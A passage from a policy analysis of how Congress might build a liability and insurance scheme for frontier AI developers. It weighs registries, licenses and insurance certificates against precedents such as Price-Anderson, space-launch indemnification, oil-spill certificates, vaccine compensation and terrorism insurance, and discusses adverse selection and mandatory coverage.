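| SAFE AI Act draft | Pass government tests and meet federal standards | Yes | Liability for a model's unintended actions |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Undergo independent verification | Yes | None reported |

New York's registry is the only one of these that a legislature could use soon. It will identify large developers, record who owns them and collect money from them every year. The legislature would need to add a duty to carry insurance and a penalty large enough to enforce it. Even then, New York couldn't commit federal money, and its limit on liability wouldn't normally bind a court applying another state's law. A victim in Ohio might sue for more than the New York limit, and the developer's insurer would have to price the policy for that risk.

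California's system is better suited to recording accidents than to enrolling companies in a liability scheme. Its incident reports could help an official decide whether an event qualified for payment, because they record when the developer knew about a problem and what it said at the time. The state would first have to let insurers, victims or a court see the reports.

CAISI's testing agreements carry the federal government's signature, which state law can't supply. They are the nearest AI equivalent of the Department of Energy's contracts. But Congress specifically authorized that department to promise money not yet appropriated, and CAISI would need similar authority before it could indemnify anyone. The accord is an even weaker basis for coverage, because any of its six signatories could leave when asked to pay for another company's accident.

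The MONITOR Act's approval would be the most useful for a liability scheme, because Congress could make insurance a condition of approval, as it does for reactors. Its main drawback is that developers would need it only before release, and a model can do damage while its developer is testing it or using it internally. Reactor coverage starts earlier in the process, when fuel reaches the site. To start AI coverage at a similar point, the bill would need to require insurance before training ends, or at least before the developer's staff begin to use the model.

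The SAFE AI Act already places its tests at that earlier stage and creates a liability that insurance could cover. Its drafters would still need to specify who must buy insurance, how much they must buy, and what document proves they have it. The drafters have time to do so because the text is a discussion draft and Beyer says its sponsors want comments.

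## Would a registry be enough, or would the scheme need a license?

A registry could do most of what a reactor license does for Price-Anderson, as long as Congress made it illegal to operate without registering and let officials remove any developer whose insurance lapsed. But registration wouldn't establish whether a developer was safe enough for the public to share its losses. Congress might manage without that judgment if developers and their insurers carried the risk themselves, but doing so would be much harder once the law capped liability or promised federal money.

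### The Carnegie proposal for a registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments require developers to register any model near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, training methods and known capabilities to a secure government office, but wouldn't hand over the model itself. The Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry, and might be able to start it under existing export-control law, before Congress passed anything new.

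The plan would also make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers could ask a developer for evidence of registration, and the government could deregister a developer that lied. The proposal is therefore much closer to licensing than the word "registry" suggests, because customers could not legally use the models of a developer that lost its registration.

Registration still leaves officials with much less to decide than licensing does. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes licensing as a process in which officials review and deliberate before the activity starts, and registration as closer to ticking boxes.

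Cuéllar co-wrote both papers, and their positions are closer than one might expect. Guha and colleagues are wary of registration for its own sake, but think it is most clearly useful when it informs a government decision. Under a liability scheme, the government would have to make several such decisions, including who must buy insurance and how much each developer must pay into a pool.

McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues developed the idea in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Their registry would hold both commercial and safety information, and developers would report a model before releasing it to the public. A liability scheme would need developers to register before training, and would have to make part of the registry public. A hospital with a claim needs the developer's legal name, insurer and policy limit, but not details of how the developer trained its model.

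### Replacing the license one function at a time

Besides a registry, Congress has two substitutes for a license. One is a certificate of insurance, which here means a document that a government office issues once a company proves it can pay claims. The other is a statutory definition, which needs no paperwork because the law covers any company that fits its description.

Suppose two companies train a model together and a third sells access to it. A registry would require them to name one legal entity as the developer before they started, and a certificate would also name that entity's insurer. If the law only defined "developer", a court might have to decide years later which company fit the definition. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids that dispute by making every developer of the model liable for the full damages. But each of them would then want to insure against the same accident,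 which would waste some of the limited insurance available.

If the scheme relies on a definition instead of a dated registry entry or certificate, it may be hard to establish when a company first met it. A developer could pass 10^26 operations in the middle of a training run, and only the developer would have the records. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to file before any run they expect to exceed the threshold.

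One advantage of defining covered developers in a federal statute is that Congress could impose strict liability on all of them directly. Price-Anderson instead relies on signed agreements to change what victims have to prove. An office that issues certificates could add financial conditions, such as requiring the insurer to accept claims directly from victims. But neither that office nor a registrar could make a developer protect its models better against theft unless Congress gave them a power well beyond checking forms and funds.

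Enforcing an insurance requirement takes little official judgment. Under section 41112 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, an airline's operating certificate "does not remain in effect unless the carrier complies" with the insurance rules, so an airline that lets its coverage lapse loses its certificate without anyone having to revoke it. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview written with AI in mind, puts the 2022 minimum at $20 million per aircraft for harm to people and property outside the plane. Congress could make a place on a registry lapse automatically in the same way.

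Of the substitutes for a license, a registry is the best for dividing a bill among members of a pool, because it can collect whatever figures the formula uses. Someone would have to check those figures, because a developer whose share of a $30 billion bill depended on its declared computing power would have a strong reason to understate it. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of a sample of clinical trials had broken federal reporting rules. Late reports could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

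| What the license does | Registry | Certificate of insurance | Statutory definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the payer | Yes | Yes, and the insurer too | Sometimes only after a lawsuit |
| Bounds the activity | Partly, by listing models | Partly, through the policy's terms | Yes, if Congress drafts it well |
| Dates the coverage | Yes | Yes | Poorly, without a filing |
| Carries conditions | Information and fees | Financial conditions | Legal duties for every covered developer |
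| Allows enforcement | Yes, if operating unregistered is illegal | Yes, if operating without one is illegal | Fines and lawsuits only |
| Supplies the base for assessments | Yes | A list of companies, but not their risk | No |

Together, the three substitutes fill every row. Congress would define the covered developers, require them to register, and forbid them to operate without a current certificate. Strictly speaking, the certificate would be a license, because a developer would need a government document to operate lawfully. But it would be a very narrow license, because the official issuing it would check whether the developer can pay and would have no say over whether its models are safe.

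### Collecting the money after a disaster

Suppose a model causes a disaster, the pool asks four other developers for $3 billion each, and one refuses. If that developer has the money and wants to stay in business, the threat of losing its license might persuade it to pay. The threat of losing its registration would work equally well if the consequences were the same. Neither threat would raise money from a developer that has none, and the company that caused the disaster may well be bankrupt by then.

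The stronger tools for securing payment don't require a license. Each developer could give the pool a letter of credit beforehand, so that a bank would owe the $3 billion if the developer didn't pay. At a fee of 1% a year, that would cost each developer $30 million annually. Catastrophe bonds would also set money aside in advance. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which is useful as a first layer but far smaller than a $15 billion pool. Even without licensing developers, Congress could also copy the nuclear rule that lets the government pay a missing premium and take a lien on the company's property.

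The federal government has already stopped a model without a licensing law. On June 12, 2026, an export-control directive in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory testing. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. No systematic evaluation had found that Fable 5 was riskier than its competitors. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy interests, so a court might not let officials use them to collect an insurance premium. A liability scheme would need its own power to suspend access, and would need to give developers notice and time to pay, as reactor operators get.

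Suspension would also hurt customers. A hospital that relies on a developer's model may not be able to switch to another overnight, so officials may hesitate to act. They would probably find it easier to ban new training runs and releases while letting existing services continue. This would still put heavy pressure on a company whose competitors were releasing new models.

### Drawing a boundary around software

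A reactor license covers activity at a particular plant. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That suits a liability scheme because, as Guha and colleagues point out, people can make a model more capable after release by training it further, prompting it differently or connecting it to other software. A scheme based on capabilities could therefore start to cover a model without anyone noticing, whereas under a scheme based on developers the company would already be insured.

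Registering frontier developers rather than models would also keep the list short, perhaps to ten names. Guha and colleagues worry that a register of models could overwhelm officials, since Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 models when they wrote.

A rule based on developers still needs a limit. Google also sells phones, for example, and an AI pool shouldn't pay for a phone battery fire. Congress could limit coverage to harm that arises from training, running or supplying a frontier model, but it would also have to decide whether that includes harm from copies that other people have modified or stolen. A license wouldn't settle this any better than a registry would, because it binds only the company that holds it and not someone who downloads a copy in another country.

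Koonin's broader objection to regulating AI development, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, is that no single country can control what exists, because dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions do frontier research, much of the knowledge is public, and computing power is for sale. This is a serious problem for a law meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, but a smaller one for a liability scheme, which mainly needs to reach companies with money and American customers. Those companies are fairly easy to find. Neither a liability scheme nor a licensing agency would catch a secret project.

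### Safety when the public shares the losses

Suppose Congress caps liability at $15 billion for one accident, and a private insurer covers the first $500 million. The insurer will want accidents to be rare, because every large one costs it money. It has much less reason to care how large they are. If *I* is the limit of the policy and *L* is the loss, the insurer pays

*the smaller of I and L*

A safeguard that reduced a $50 billion disaster to $5 billion would save the insurer nothing, because it pays $500 million either way. The other members of the pool would gain from the safeguard, but they pay nothing toward losses above $15 billion. Those losses fall on victims, or on taxpayers if Congress funds compensation.

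This is why the Supreme Court's reliance on safety review in *Duke Power* matters for AI. If neither the insurer nor the industry has a reason to prevent the very worst outcomes, someone else must prevent them, and a licensing agency could do so by refusing permission to developers with poor safeguards.

Congress could instead give every registered developer a liability cap without prior approval, and take it away from any that broke a published safety rule. But that threat would do little to deter a judgment-proof developer. A company with $10 billion in assets, for example, gains nothing from a $15 billion cap because it couldn't pay that much anyway. An inspection before an accident would affect that company's behavior much more.

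Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest a middle course in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and a liability cap would give developers a reason to seek certification. They present Price-Anderson as evidence that a cap can encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. Price-Anderson is an odd precedent for this, because reactor operators can't opt out of either the standards or the insurance. Some developers might still seek certification, since they would otherwise face unlimited liability. But the certifying body would have to examine developers about as closely as a licensing agency would, or they could get the cap without adopting strict safety practices.

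### Tests from rockets, oil tankers and vaccines

Congress has built liability schemes for other dangerous activities, and it has attached them in quite different ways.

A company needs a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) license to launch a commercial rocket from the United States, and an American company also needs one to launch abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that the FAA reviews safety, national security, the payload, environmental effects and the company's ability to pay. Section 50914 of title 51 of the U.S. Code requires the licensee to have enough insurance or other funds "to compensate for the maximum probable loss".

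The eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines the maximum probable loss, for harm to the public, as the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. Suppose a launch has a 1 in 1 million chance of dropping debris that does $80 million of damage, and a 1 in 50 million chance of hitting a stadium and doing $2 billion. The company has to insure for $80 million, because the stadium accident is too unlikely to count. The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns that actual costs may exceed the estimate.

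The law requires at most $500 million of insurance for claims by the public, plus $100 million for government property. Occupational Health & Safety's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (2012) put the average insurance at about $99 million per launch. Above the insurance, section 50915 of the U.S. Code offers up to $1.5 billion of public money in 1989 dollars. Congress's auditor, GAO, put that ceiling at $3.1 billion in 2017. The licensee is responsible for anything beyond that, and the government won't pay for the licensee's willful misconduct.

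The public money isn't guaranteed, because Congress has to provide it, normally by approving a compensation plan after the accident. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) therefore argues that the offer isn't true indemnification. No claim had reached the government's layer by 2012. SpaceNews reports that lawmakers extended the offer's expiration from September 2025 to September 2028.

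Companies can also fly reusable suborbital rockets under a permit, which is a lighter form of approval. Permit holders must be insured too, but the offer of public money in section 50915 "does not apply to permits". Congress therefore required insurance even under the lighter approval, but kept the public money for companies that had passed the fuller review. An AI scheme could similarly tie insurance to a registry and federal protection to a license.

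An AI scheme would have more trouble copying the FAA's calculation. Engineers can estimate where launch debris will fall and how many people live there. For a new AI model, nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of a $10 billion loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. Congress could avoid having to estimate that chance by requiring as much insurance as the market will sell on reasonable terms, as it does for large reactors. The FAA's policy terms would be easier to copy. An insurer can't void a launch policy because the launch company failed to pay its premium, and it still has to pay claims if the company goes bankrupt.

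For oil spills, the government issues a document that deals only with money, called a certificate of financial responsibility. The U.S. Coast Guard's *About Vessel Certification* describes these certificates as a way to make polluters pay for cleanup. Section 2716 of title 33 of the U.S. Code applies to most ships over 300 gross tons that use any place under American jurisdiction, and to tankers over 100 gross tons, regardless of which country's flag they fly. The owner must show that it has enough money to cover its liability up to the limit set by the Code. If it can't, the government must withhold the clearance the ship needs to depart.

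The amount depends on the ship's size, so officials don't have to estimate the chance of a spill. In 2006 Congress set the liability limit for a large double-hulled tanker at $1,900 per gross ton, or $16 million if that was more. A tanker of 100,000 gross tons therefore needed proof of ability to pay $190 million, and inflation adjustments have since raised the figure. An AI scheme could use computing power or revenue instead of tonnage.

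A simple formula can also set the requirement far too low. The U.S. Code usually requires proof of $35 million in funds for an offshore oil facility in federal waters, rising to at most $150 million if the risk justifies it. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 cost BP more than $60 billion. Victims could collect because BP was enormous, and the required funds contributed very little. A frontier developer with fewer assets could meet a requirement of that size and still leave most of its victims unpaid.

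Under the oil-spill law, a shipowner loses the liability limit if the spill resulted from gross negligence, willful misconduct or a violation of certain federal safety rules. But the owner must still satisfy ship inspectors, who check seaworthiness separately, so the certificate doesn't have to cover it.

Childhood vaccines come under a liability scheme by being listed and taxed. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had led some manufacturers to stop making vaccines. Manufacturers pay a tax into a trust fund of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, or $2.25 for a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot. If a child suffers a listed injury within a listed time, the family doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the program normally presumes that the vaccine was the cause. The program pays for medical care,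 up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death.

Families generally have to file a claim with the federal vaccine injury compensation program before they can sue a manufacturer. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the law that created the program also bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Manufacturers get this protection without joining a pool or proving that they can pay claims.

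A tax could fund an AI pool with very little paperwork. A charge of 0.5% on $100 billion of industry revenue would raise $500 million a year. But at that rate it would take 30 years to raise $15 billion, so a tax would suit frequent small claims better than one huge disaster. The list of injuries used for vaccines would be even harder to copy. Officials can list a vaccine's side effects because doctors have given the same product to millions of children, whereas an AI catastrophe might be unlike anything before it.

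The vaccine tax is also the same whether a product is safe or risky, so it doesn't reward safety improvements. Congress can tolerate this because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses every vaccine. According to Guha and colleagues, a manufacturer must submit its laboratory and clinical studies and wait for an extensive review, which sometimes includes an inspection.

| | Rocket launches | Oil tankers | Childhood vaccines |
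|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the company in | An FAA license or permit | Using an American port or waters | Selling a listed and taxed vaccine |
| Who pays first | The company's insurer | The owner or its guarantor | A trust fund |
| Legal protection for the company | Possible public money, for licensees only | A limit based on tonnage | Restrictions on lawsuits |
| Who checks safety | The FAA, before granting the license | Ship inspectors | The FDA, before granting a license |

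The oil and vaccine schemes show that liability rules can apply without requiring their own license. But they are poor precedents for leaving safety unregulated, because in every industry in the table an official checks safety before the public is exposed. If Congress capped AI developers' liability in return for registration alone, it would give them a deal that none of these industries gets.

### The dispute over licensing developers

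Licensing once had industry support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it to the Senate in May 2023, according to Guha and colleagues. Hawley and Blumenthal's framework that year would have required a license for sophisticated general-purpose models, with testing before release, incident reports and audits.

The best argument for including licensing in a liability scheme is that developers should give something in return for a cap on their liability. Opponents can reply that insurers and independent verifiers would impose safety conditions without a new agency. That reply is fairly good for ordinary accidents but weaker for the largest ones, where most of the loss would exceed the insurer's policy limit.

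Supporters of licensing also want the government to be able to stop an uninsured developer. Somebody does need this power, but a compulsory insurance certificate would provide it. An official can check whether a policy is in force without knowing anything about AI.

The main objection to licensing is that officials can't judge a model's risk in advance. Guha and colleagues contrast models with cars, which regulators can crash-test because they know how people drive. A general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Officials do approve AI products with much narrower uses, including 950 medical devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Another difficulty is that developers update their models often, and officials would have to decide which updates need a new license. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that setting up an agency and its standards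 could take years. Third Way favors mandatory checks but says that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models reliably.

A license could require a developer to run particular tests, protect its models from theft, report incidents and stay insured, without certifying that the models are safe. The FAA similarly relied on flexible rules about a company's process when reusable rockets were new and had few established safety practices. It later concluded that those rules were too general and unclear, and replaced them. An AI agency's first rules would probably be vague too, so it would need the authority to rewrite them quickly.

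Licensing may also protect large companies from competition. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and they warn that an industry can capture the agency that licenses it. The launch companies' trade association made a similar complaint to Congress in 2024, saying that licensing cost millions of dollars per mission and that early consultations with the FAA could last years. SpaceX carries out about five of every six American launches, but this is weak evidence that licensing keeps competitors out, because SpaceX also has cheap reusable rockets.

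Delay would matter more to frontier developers than fees. A company that can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations can also pay to apply for a license. But the FAA said in 2024 that it took 151 days on average to issue a license, and an AI developer might release two models in that time. Newer FAA licenses partly reduce the delay by covering many launches of one family of rockets. An AI agency could likewise license the developer once and review only major changes in what its models can do. A registry would be faster still, though the developer would have to wait for an insurer instead, and insurers have no legal deadline.

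Licensing may need only a modest staff. The FAA's space office had 158 employees in August 2024, roughly two-thirds of them working on licensing, and the industry carried out 113 launches and reentries in the 2023 fiscal year. There are far fewer frontier developers than there were launches and reentries. It would be hard to hire people who understand the models, because the developers want the same people and can pay them more.

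The objection about research and open release is harder to answer. Guha and colleagues note that much of what the public knows about large models comes from outside researchers and from open models, which anyone can download. Open access also helps people find security flaws. A high threshold would exempt most academic work, but not a company that wanted to publish a frontier model.

A registry wouldn't fully solve this problem either. If it required insurance, the developer would have to insure copies it could neither monitor nor recall. An insurer might refuse, or charge so much that the developer kept the model private. Congress could limit a developer's responsibility for published copies, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does after five years, but people harmed by a copy after that date would need someone else to pay them.

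## Should coverage be optional or compulsory?

Reactor operators can't decline Price-Anderson coverage, but Congress could let AI developers choose whether to join a liability scheme. The safest developers would then have the most reason to stay out, unless members got something valuable, such as a cap on their liability. A compulsory scheme would keep every developer in, but it would do little for safety if developers could satisfy it with small policies or with insurance companies they owned.

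### How an optional pool loses its safest members

When an insurer charges everyone the same price, the customers most likely to have an accident get the best deal. They tend to buy the insurance while safer customers leave, a pattern called adverse selection.

Suppose five developers expect to owe damages of $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $100 million a year. A pool offers to pay these damages in return for a flat annual fee. The expected total is $200 million, so the pool charges each developer $40 million.

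The three safest developers would spend less by paying their own damages, so they leave. The two that remain expect to owe $140 million between them, so the fee rises to $70 million each. The developer expecting $40 million of damages then leaves, and the most dangerous developer is left to cover its damages alone.

| Annual fee | Expected damages of each member | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $10m, $20m, $30m, $40m, $100m | The three safest |
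| $70 million | $40m, $100m | The developer expecting $40m |
| $100 million | $100m | Nobody |

Now suppose that members also get a liability cap worth $35 million a year to each of them. The safest developer pays $40 million for $10 million of damages and a $35 million cap, so it comes out $5 million ahead. The others gain more, and all five stay. If *L* is a developer's expected damages, *V* the value of the cap and *F* the fee, the developer stays as long as

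*L + V ≥ F*

A cap could be worth that much to a very large company. If it limited liability for a $40 billion disaster to $5 billion, the company would save $35 billion. If the disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, that saving would be worth an average of $35 million a year, or $175 million a year across five such developers. Victims would lose what the companies saved, unless taxpayers compensated them.

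If the cap were worth slightly less, optional coverage could fail completely. With a cap worth $25 million a year, the safest developer would leave, and the fee would rise to $47.5 million. The next safest developers would then leave in turn, raising the fee to about $57 million and then $70 million, until only the most dangerous developer remained.

The example assumes that developers know their own expected damages, that the pool has no running costs, and that nobody will pay extra for certainty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) also treats firms as typically risk-neutral, but a young company might well pay more than its expected damages to avoid bankruptcy. The example also assumes that developers could pay what they owed. If the most dangerous developer were judgment-proof and expected to pay only $60 million a year without insurance, it too would leave when the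 fee reached $70 million, and the pool would be empty.

Risk-based fees would help. If the pool charged each developer its own expected damages, the safest would pay $10 million and wouldn't subsidize anyone. But a rough classification might not be enough. Suppose the pool could tell only that three developers were fairly safe and two were not. Its fees would start at $20 million for the first group and $70 million for the second, and the safer members of each group would leave until only the developers expecting $30 million and $100 million in damages remained.

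### Liability protection for companies that apply

The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers an optional liability cap to companies that sell products and services meant to prevent or limit terrorism, such as airport explosives scanners. Congress worried that sellers would keep such products off the market for fear of lawsuits after an attack. A seller can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection or sell under ordinary tort law.

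Under title 6 of the U.S. Code, officials consider how well the product works, how large and unpredictable the seller's liability could be, and whether the seller would withhold the product without protection. If they approve it, the seller must carry liability insurance in an amount the department sets, and its liability for an attack can't exceed that amount. If the department requires $50 million and a bomb scanner misses a bomb that does $900 million of harm, the victims could collect at most $50 million from the seller. If the product has also passed a fuller review, the seller gets a further defense, which victims can overcome only by proving that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it applied.

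Adverse selection does less damage under the SAFETY Act because there is no shared insurance pool. Each seller buys its own policy, so a careful seller doesn't pay for a careless competitor. The scheme is also only partly optional, since a company that wants the liability cap has to buy the insurance.

The same deal would leave victims of an AI disaster with very little. If a developer's liability were capped at the amount of its insurance, and it had the $300 million in coverage that OpenAI reportedly carries, victims of a $40 billion disaster could collect less than 1% of their losses from the developer. The reason for offering protection is also weaker, because a frontier model could make an attack possible, whereas a scanner is built to stop someone else's attack.

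A dispute over the 2017 Las Vegas concert shooting shows how much can depend on the definition of a covered event. A security contractor at the concert had SAFETY Act protection. In 2018 MGM Resorts, which owned the site, asked federal courts to rule that the Act barred survivors' claims against MGM too, although the Secretary of Homeland Security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled for up to $800 million before a court ruled on its argument.

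### Terrorism insurance that customers can refuse

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary business policies. The attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and insurers began to exclude terrorism. According to Trout, the premium per dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage with most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on much the same terms as coverage for other losses. Insurers can charge for it, within state law, and customers can refuse it.

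In return, the federal government shares the insurers' losses. Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in eligible premiums last year and owes $700 million after an attack. It pays a deductible of 20% of those premiums, or $200 million. The government pays 80% of the other $500 million, so the insurer pays $300 million in total. The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary has certified the attack as terrorism and the industry's losses for the year exceed $200 million. Insurers and the government together pay at most $100 billion a year.

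The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) measures how many customers accept the offer. In 2003, the program's first full year, 27% of policies included terrorism coverage. The share rose to about 60% by 2006 and was 76% in 2025.

| Share that includes terrorism coverage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 79% | 76% |
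| Premiums | 58% | 56% |
| Maximum property payouts | 51% | 41% |
| Maximum liability payouts | 59% | 77% |

Counting policies gives a small shop the same weight as a skyscraper. Measured by maximum payout, less than half of property insurance covers terrorism. These figures leave out companies that insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, so large businesses may have more terrorism coverage than the table shows.

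The scheme hasn't unraveled, partly because the coverage is cheap and lenders often require it. Many insurers include it in an ordinary policy at no charge, and those that do charge add less than 3% to the premium on average. Still, a separate terrorism policy cost $554 per $1 million of coverage in 2025, compared with $27 within an ordinary policy, and the Federal Insurance Office takes this as a sign that customers who buy separate policies are at higher risk of attack.

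The 76% take-up of terrorism coverage is weak evidence that AI developers would insure voluntarily. A building owner who declines terrorism coverage risks losing the building, whereas a developer that declines liability coverage leaves much of the risk with other people, especially if it couldn't afford to compensate them. And in a pool with five potential members, 80% take-up would leave out one developer, which could be the one that causes a disaster.

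Optional programs can also expire. The federal terrorism insurance program runs out on December 31, 2027, unless Congress extends it. The House voted to do so in June (Hemenway 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*), by 373 to 15 (Recamara 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both versions would extend the program for seven years, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Newsroom America lists terrorism insurance among the bills due for a House vote in the week of December 7. Insurers want an answer well before the deadline because they are already negotiating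 policies that run past it.

### What a mandate could add

Developers have reasons to buy too little insurance even at a fair price, such as being judgment-proof. Trout adds that a developer pays the full cost of its safety research while its competitors get much of the benefit, and that one company's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would gain from safety improvements at all of them. Trout compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbors, and an insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to care about all the houses.

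A mandate wouldn't automatically create such an insurer. Trout contrasts a mandate that he thinks would achieve little with one he favors.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What for | A wide range of harms, many of them small | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
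| Exclusions | Insurers can write many | None for named risks, such as biological attacks |
| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including a company's own | Financially strong outside insurers or a mutual |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete to enter a new market. They would probably sell small policies cheaply, exclude catastrophes where they could, and learn about the risk from claims as they came in. That can work for errors such as a chatbot giving customers wrong prices, but catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn about them this way.

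The narrow mandate would make the insurer study the risk beforehand, because one accident could cost it $2 billion. But nobody sells such a policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of coverage for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million.

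Trout would encourage developers to fill the gap with a mutual. If they didn't, regulators could make insurers offer the coverage through a joint underwriting association, in which insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. He expects an association to lead to higher premiums and less spending on safety, because it wouldn't return its surplus to developers as a mutual would. Either one would probably be the only insurer in the market.

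### Will the insurer make anyone safer?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay for an accident. An insurer can limit it by setting a deductible, so that the customer pays the first part of a loss, or by requiring safety measures as a condition of coverage. Compulsory insurance reduces harm only if these terms increase customers' care by more than the coverage itself reduces it.

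Insurers don't always try very hard to make their customers safer. In a competitive market, an insurer that spends money on a customer's safety may lose that customer to a cheaper rival, which then gets the benefit. Insurers told Trout that they concentrate their efforts on customers with limits above roughly $100 million. An insurer may also get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. Trout describes cyber insurers' lawyers preventing investigators from sharing findings with the breached company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

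Strict liability would remove much of the reason to do this, because victims wouldn't need evidence of negligence. It would also change the incentives of a single industry insurer. If courts judge negligence by comparing a developer with its peers, an insurer that covers all of them can keep claims down by keeping the usual safety standard low. Under strict liability, weak standards would cost the insurer money.

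The studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites support his preference for a mandate covering only catastrophes. They suggest that insuring firms against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made them more careless, while insuring them against large spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce the harm. These results do not show that the narrower mandate would work for AI, however, because the dangers of leaking tanks are far better understood than those of frontier models.

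Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic, arguing that insurers will struggle to tell safe AI companies from dangerous ones, as they have in cybersecurity. Trout concedes much of this but replies that even a crude premium, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would discourage excessive deployment. That is a reasonable case for charging developers something, but a crude premium gives no discount for spending more on testing and would still drive safer developers out of an optional pool.

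Trout's most striking evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of a single reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. The insurers may have been partly lucky, since they charge extra when they are uncertain, which would raise the implied risk whether or not they understood reactors.

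Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't considered, such as the September 11 attacks and the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout therefore wants a mandate that lists the AI risks it covers and perhaps requires regular searches for new ones. In a similar exercise for the terrorism program, the Federal Insurance Office gives insurers a hypothetical attack and asks what they would lose. Its 2026 scenario was set in Ashburn, Virginia, a data center hub, and included cyber losses.

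### Companies that insure themselves

A captive is an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive and buys a policy from it. The developer is formally insured, but if a model causes $500 million of harm, its own corporate group bears the loss. No outsider has to judge the developer's safety or risk money on that judgment.

Trout says Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captive insurers, and expects large developers to use them if ordinary coverage is scarce. Smaller competitors would have to pay outside insurers or go without coverage. He would therefore not allow developers to satisfy the mandate through a captive that serves only its parent. A mutual would still qualify, because no single member controls it.

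Captives do insure risks that other insurers avoid. The Federal Insurance Office counted 647 American captives that wrote terrorism coverage under the program in 2025, often for city-center property or for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks. Victims can also reach money in a well-regulated captive more easily than money the parent has already spent on computing power. Congress could let captives count toward the mandate if they bought most of their protection from outside reinsurers, which would restore an independent assessment of the risk. Congress would have to make this a firm condition, because only 11% of the captives in the terrorism program reported reinsurance that covers a certified attack, even though captives as a group reinsure a larger share of their risks than other insurers do.

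### Objections to making insurance compulsory

A mandate could stop work on AI if developers couldn't buy the required coverage. Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, answers that a company that can't afford its premium is taking risks that society would be better off without. This argument is persuasive only if the premium reflects the risk. Early premiums for frontier AI would also reflect insurers' ignorance, and a careful developer could face a prohibitive price because nobody knew how to assess its model. Raising the required amount of coverage in steps, as insurers became willing to sell more, would reduce this danger.

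Critics also fear that insurers would lobby against any expansion of developers' liability. Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced the major tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. This is only mildly reassuring, because a single AI insurer with a handful of powerful customers might be better organized than the insurers of that period.

Private oversight could also give Congress an excuse not to build expertise in government. Trout takes this concern seriously, but notes that insurers sometimes push for stricter public rules, as they did for airbags in cars. They would have less reason, though, to push for rules about losses above their policy limits. Weil suggests keeping public oversight of the most extreme risks, requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and making them liable for false assessments. Disclosure would also give a regulator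 some of the expertise that Trout's critics fear it would lack.

### Could Congress impose a cap or a mandate?

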